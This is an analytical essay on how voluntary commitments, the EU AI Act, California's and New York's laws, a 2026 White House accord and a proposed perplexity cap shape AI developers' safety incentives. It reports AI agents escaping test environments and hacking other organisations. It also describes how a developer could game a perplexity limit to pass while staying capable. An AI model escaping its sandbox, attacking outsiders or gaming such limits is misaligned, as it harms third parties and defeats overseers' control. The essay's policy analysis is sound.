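AI companies made their first joint safety commitments without a disaster like Bhopal or Deepwater Horizon to prompt them. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test new models for dangers such as help with chemical weapons, share what they learned about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and report publicly what their models could and could not do.

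The first seven companies' promises to the White House applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so they did not bind a company that only caught up with the leader. The September group's promises applied to any model that beat the company's own best. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance and no penalty for a breach, and a signatory could stop complying without telling anyone.

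In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the 16 signatories had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and answered them using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged only about half.

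The study measures what the public can verify, which matters a good deal when no one inspects compliance with a rule. But a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and one that guards its models well may prefer not to explain how. Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off, and some of the companies that scored zero on theft hardly develop models. A high score also does not prove that the promise changed anything, since OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, months before the first commitments.

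The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They are among the largest developers, and have the most staff to write reports and probably the most to lose from a scandal. The rest had little reason to catch up. Apple, for example, is unlikely to have sold fewer phones because it came last. The commitments recorded what companies said they would do but barely changed what they stood to gain or lose by doing it.

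### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The 20 signatories include Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and three Chinese developers (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), but not DeepSeek.

The text was stricter than the White House's. Each company was to state the level at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. On paper this required a level of safety, but each company chose its own.

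The signatories also promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR counted twelve companies with published policies by March, all of them signatories, so roughly three in five signatories had published more or less on time. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs only in February, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. xAI published a draft on the first day of the summit and said it would revise it within three months, but took until August to do so. Mistral and Zhipu were among the eight signatories that METR did not list.

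Missing the deadline had no formal consequences, and neither did disputes over the rest of the text. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published no safety information about the model until some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent about testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

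Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments but still withdrew its own central promise in February 2026. The commitments would be more useful in an assurance game, because twelve published frameworks are easier to compare than firms' private intentions. They also gave legislators a model to work from.

### Three laws

Companies cannot withdraw from a law, although they can sometimes avoid operating where it applies. Three laws now deal specifically with the most capable AI models.

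| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strictest duties fall on** | Makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations and sold in the EU | Developers that train with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies as in California |
| **In force** | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
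| **Time to report a serious incident** | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Highest penalty** | 3 per cent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is more, and removal from the market | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Who decides what is safe enough** | The company first, but the European Commission can disagree | The company | The company |

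The AI Act comes closest to requiring a level of safety. Makers of all general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the largest must also test their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (those that could do widespread harm across the EU), report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure. A company that described a serious risk but did not reduce it would break the law.

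But "adequate" security and "reduced" risk are vague terms, so the EU had independent experts draw up a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, a company writes a framework, defines tiers of risk, and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable by its own criteria. This is close to the Seoul promise, except that the Commission can now test the model itself and reach a different conclusion. A company may leave the code, but it then has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

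Whether this makes skipping safeguards unprofitable depends on which penalty the Commission would use. Suppose a developer with yearly sales of €100 billion would gain €10 billion by skipping a safeguard, and the Commission would catch it half the time. The largest fine is €3 billion, so the expected fine is only €1.5 billion and the developer still profits. Now suppose that Europe provides a fifth of the developer's sales and that the Commission would also take the model off the European market for a year. That adds €10 billion to the expected loss, bringing it to €11.5 billion, which is more than the developer would gain. The power to withdraw a model therefore matters far more than the fine, but officials will be most reluctant to use it once hospitals and tax offices depend on the model.

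### The first European cases

In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. So far the Commission has only sent the companies questions, which it did in October, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the answers.

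These breaches came to light largely because the companies disclosed them. OpenAI announced in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. A victim may notice a break-in on its own, but only the developer knows when an agent has escaped without doing visible damage. If the Commission fines two companies that came forward, a third may disclose less. The Commission could reduce this risk by lowering fines for companies that disclose breaches and treating concealment as a separate offence.

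The Act also exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, as Stanciuc notes, but legal experts have questioned whether the law reaches that far. Constantin (2026) had already reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers contested this. The question matters well beyond these two cases because frontier developers now use their newest models internally before anyone else can, partly to speed up their own research, and Amodei and others fear a loss of control during such use. If the exemption covers it, Europe regulates the products that developers race to release but not most of the work of developing them.

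### Promises with a fine attached

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds, outside assessments, security and the company's internal use of its own models, but sets no threshold of its own. A company could therefore comply by keeping to a lax plan, while one that missed part of a strict plan could be fined.

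Fining companies for breaking their own plans gives cautious ones a reason to promise less. If a company thinks it has a one in five chance of missing a target, including that target in its plan carries an expected fine of up to $200,000, while leaving it out or calling it an aspiration carries none. Anthropic turned many of its promises into goals in February 2026, some weeks after the law took effect. It did not give this as a reason, but the incentive favors such a change. The law also lets a company rewrite its plan if it publishes any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

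An early dispute shows how much depends on wording that the company chose. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI said the passage was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. Because OpenAI had written the framework, it was the authority on what the passage was intended to mean, a role a regulator would have had if it had written the rule.

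The fine is also tiny by the standards of the industry. A company with annual sales of 20 billion dollars takes in a million dollars about every 26 minutes. If SB 53 changes developers' incentives, it must do so mainly through reputation, since a finding by California's attorney general would probably hurt a developer more, by putting off recruits and cautious customers, than the fine would. The law does raise the chance of detection, *p*, by forbidding companies to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk and by protecting employees who report serious dangers. An engineer at the company is more likely to know that a test never took place than someone who reads only the published framework.

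New York's legislature went further at first. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The changes reduced the fines and removed the prohibition, which was the only provision that would have let a court consider whether a model was safe enough, rather than whether the company had followed its plan. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee developers. The office may matter more than the deadline in the long run if it attracts competent staff.

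Disclosure laws still have some value, as the public register of toxic emissions suggests. But AI frameworks are harder to compare than factories in that register, because the frameworks are written in prose and the register listed measured quantities, such as pounds of arsenic.

### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the United States chose another voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They include every leading American frontier developer but no Chinese one.

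The text is about a page long and asks for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which risks adding to the antitrust trouble they were already in.

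Having an auditor report to the board of the company that hired it is sensible if the company wants to know about its own failures, but it does much less for the company's rivals. In an assurance game, Google would need to know what the auditor had found at OpenAI, and OpenAI's board has no evident reason to tell it. The nuclear operators' inspectors also kept their reports confidential, but the other chief executives heard each plant's grade.

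The accord has no penalties and, as Mascellino notes, creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump said that AI firms should police themselves. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the president calls the accord "morally binding" and compares it to a constitution. A constitutional economist would object that the signatories had agreed on rules without appointing anyone to enforce them. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated the companies' signatures as proof that they were accepting responsibility. The accord's text allows that laws may eventually make sense. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president welcomed the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

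Public opinion might support firmer rules. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slower development would be good. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

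He already has a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it told AI companies in October to report incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December it met the six signatories, and the accord acquired dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

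| What each company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A published schedule for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

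The dates make it easy to see whether a company has acted, but not how well. A company can hire an auditor by December 31 and give it little to do, since the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim to have" the board committee meet.

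Still, the accord went from signature to dated tasks in just over nine weeks, much faster than the chemical industry tightened Responsible Care. The accord could also acquire a penalty without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission punishes companies for deceiving consumers, and it has often used this power against firms that broke their own privacy policies. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. The commission might penalize a company that publicly claimed to have an independent auditor but had hired one only for show. Much like SB 53, this would deter false claims about precautions far better than it would deter weak precautions.

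For now, keeping the accord requires some staff, an auditor's fee and a few board meetings. Breaking it would embarrass a firm and might displease the president. Neither burden is large compared with the value of leading the AI race.

### A limit on capability

OpenAI has proposed a different kind of rule. On 30 November 2026, hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

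OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* follows the same reasoning as the hockey players. It argues that the rules must be common so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind, and notes that OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". It also praises competition for driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. Homann would recognise this combination of hard competition and a limit that binds everyone.

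If such a limit held, it would change developers' incentives more directly than any existing rule, because it would reduce the advantage of getting far ahead. Every developer would have to stop at the same limit until it could show that going further was safe, so one that skipped precautions would get there sooner but gain only the time until its rivals arrived. In the two-developer game, the payoff of 4 for being careless alone would shrink, perhaps below the 3 for joint care. But the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it, so for now the limit is only another promise.

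OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure. It shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. A model that gives the correct next word an average probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the average rises to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. (The average is geometric, and researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the "loss".) Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, they reward the model for solving problems and behaving well.

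OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published the company's own scores, although they show competitors more clearly where it stands, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Altman linking the idea to the accord, in which the companies had agreed to set standards together.

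### Why the measure is easy to cheat

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, summarises these drawbacks with his figures.

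One drawback is that the measure misses everything a model learns in the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability o1 scores 142.5 and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have blocked the unusually large GPT-4.5 and not much else until the end of 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit on it would be more useful now than two years ago.

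Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project raise the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, and say that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. A developer could, for instance, take a model with a perplexity of 10 and train it to give a probability of one in a trillion to a few ordinary words that together make up 1 per cent of all text. This would raise its perplexity to almost 13. If the rule forbids anything below 11, the original model would fail and the altered one would pass, though the two are about equally useful and later training could put the missing words back. An inspector would probably notice the change by watching the training, but would not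 notice it from the final score alone.

The remaining drawback is that a company barred from improving its pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Because this shift in effort comes from limiting only pretraining, it is a reason to limit reinforcement learning as well, and not necessarily a reason to drop the limit on pretraining.

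In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability improved 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (range 35 to 75 per cent). If that held for the leading companies, and everyone honestly obeyed a limit on perplexity, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months (range 16 to 34). Ivanov is not sure that it would hold, especially once companies had a reason to put all their effort into the second stage, so this slowdown is best read as the most the limit could achieve. Even so, a rule that nearly halved the speed of progress would do more than any AI rule now in force.

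Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger but are harder to measure, as Anthropic found when it had to decide whether its own models had crossed a threshold. Larsen and his co-authors think a perplexity limit is a good idea, but not as good as other proposals for pacing development, and would accept it as part of a larger regime.

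The exchange worked better than most of the formal rules. OpenAI disclosed something that helped its competitors, and Anthropic matched it twelve days later, though no law or deadline required it. This is the easy first step that Homann recommended, and an example of one firm raising another's standards. However, publishing a curve is much easier than stopping at a point on it.

Companies would also disagree about where to stop. Their scores depend on the test text and how they divide it into pieces, so a perplexity of 8 at OpenAI may not mean the same as 8 at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project analyses a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. If each company measured itself only against its own best model, they would not need a common scale. But this would also keep the companies in their current order, at least in pretraining,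 and a company in second place would want a looser limit than the leader's, or something else in return for signing.
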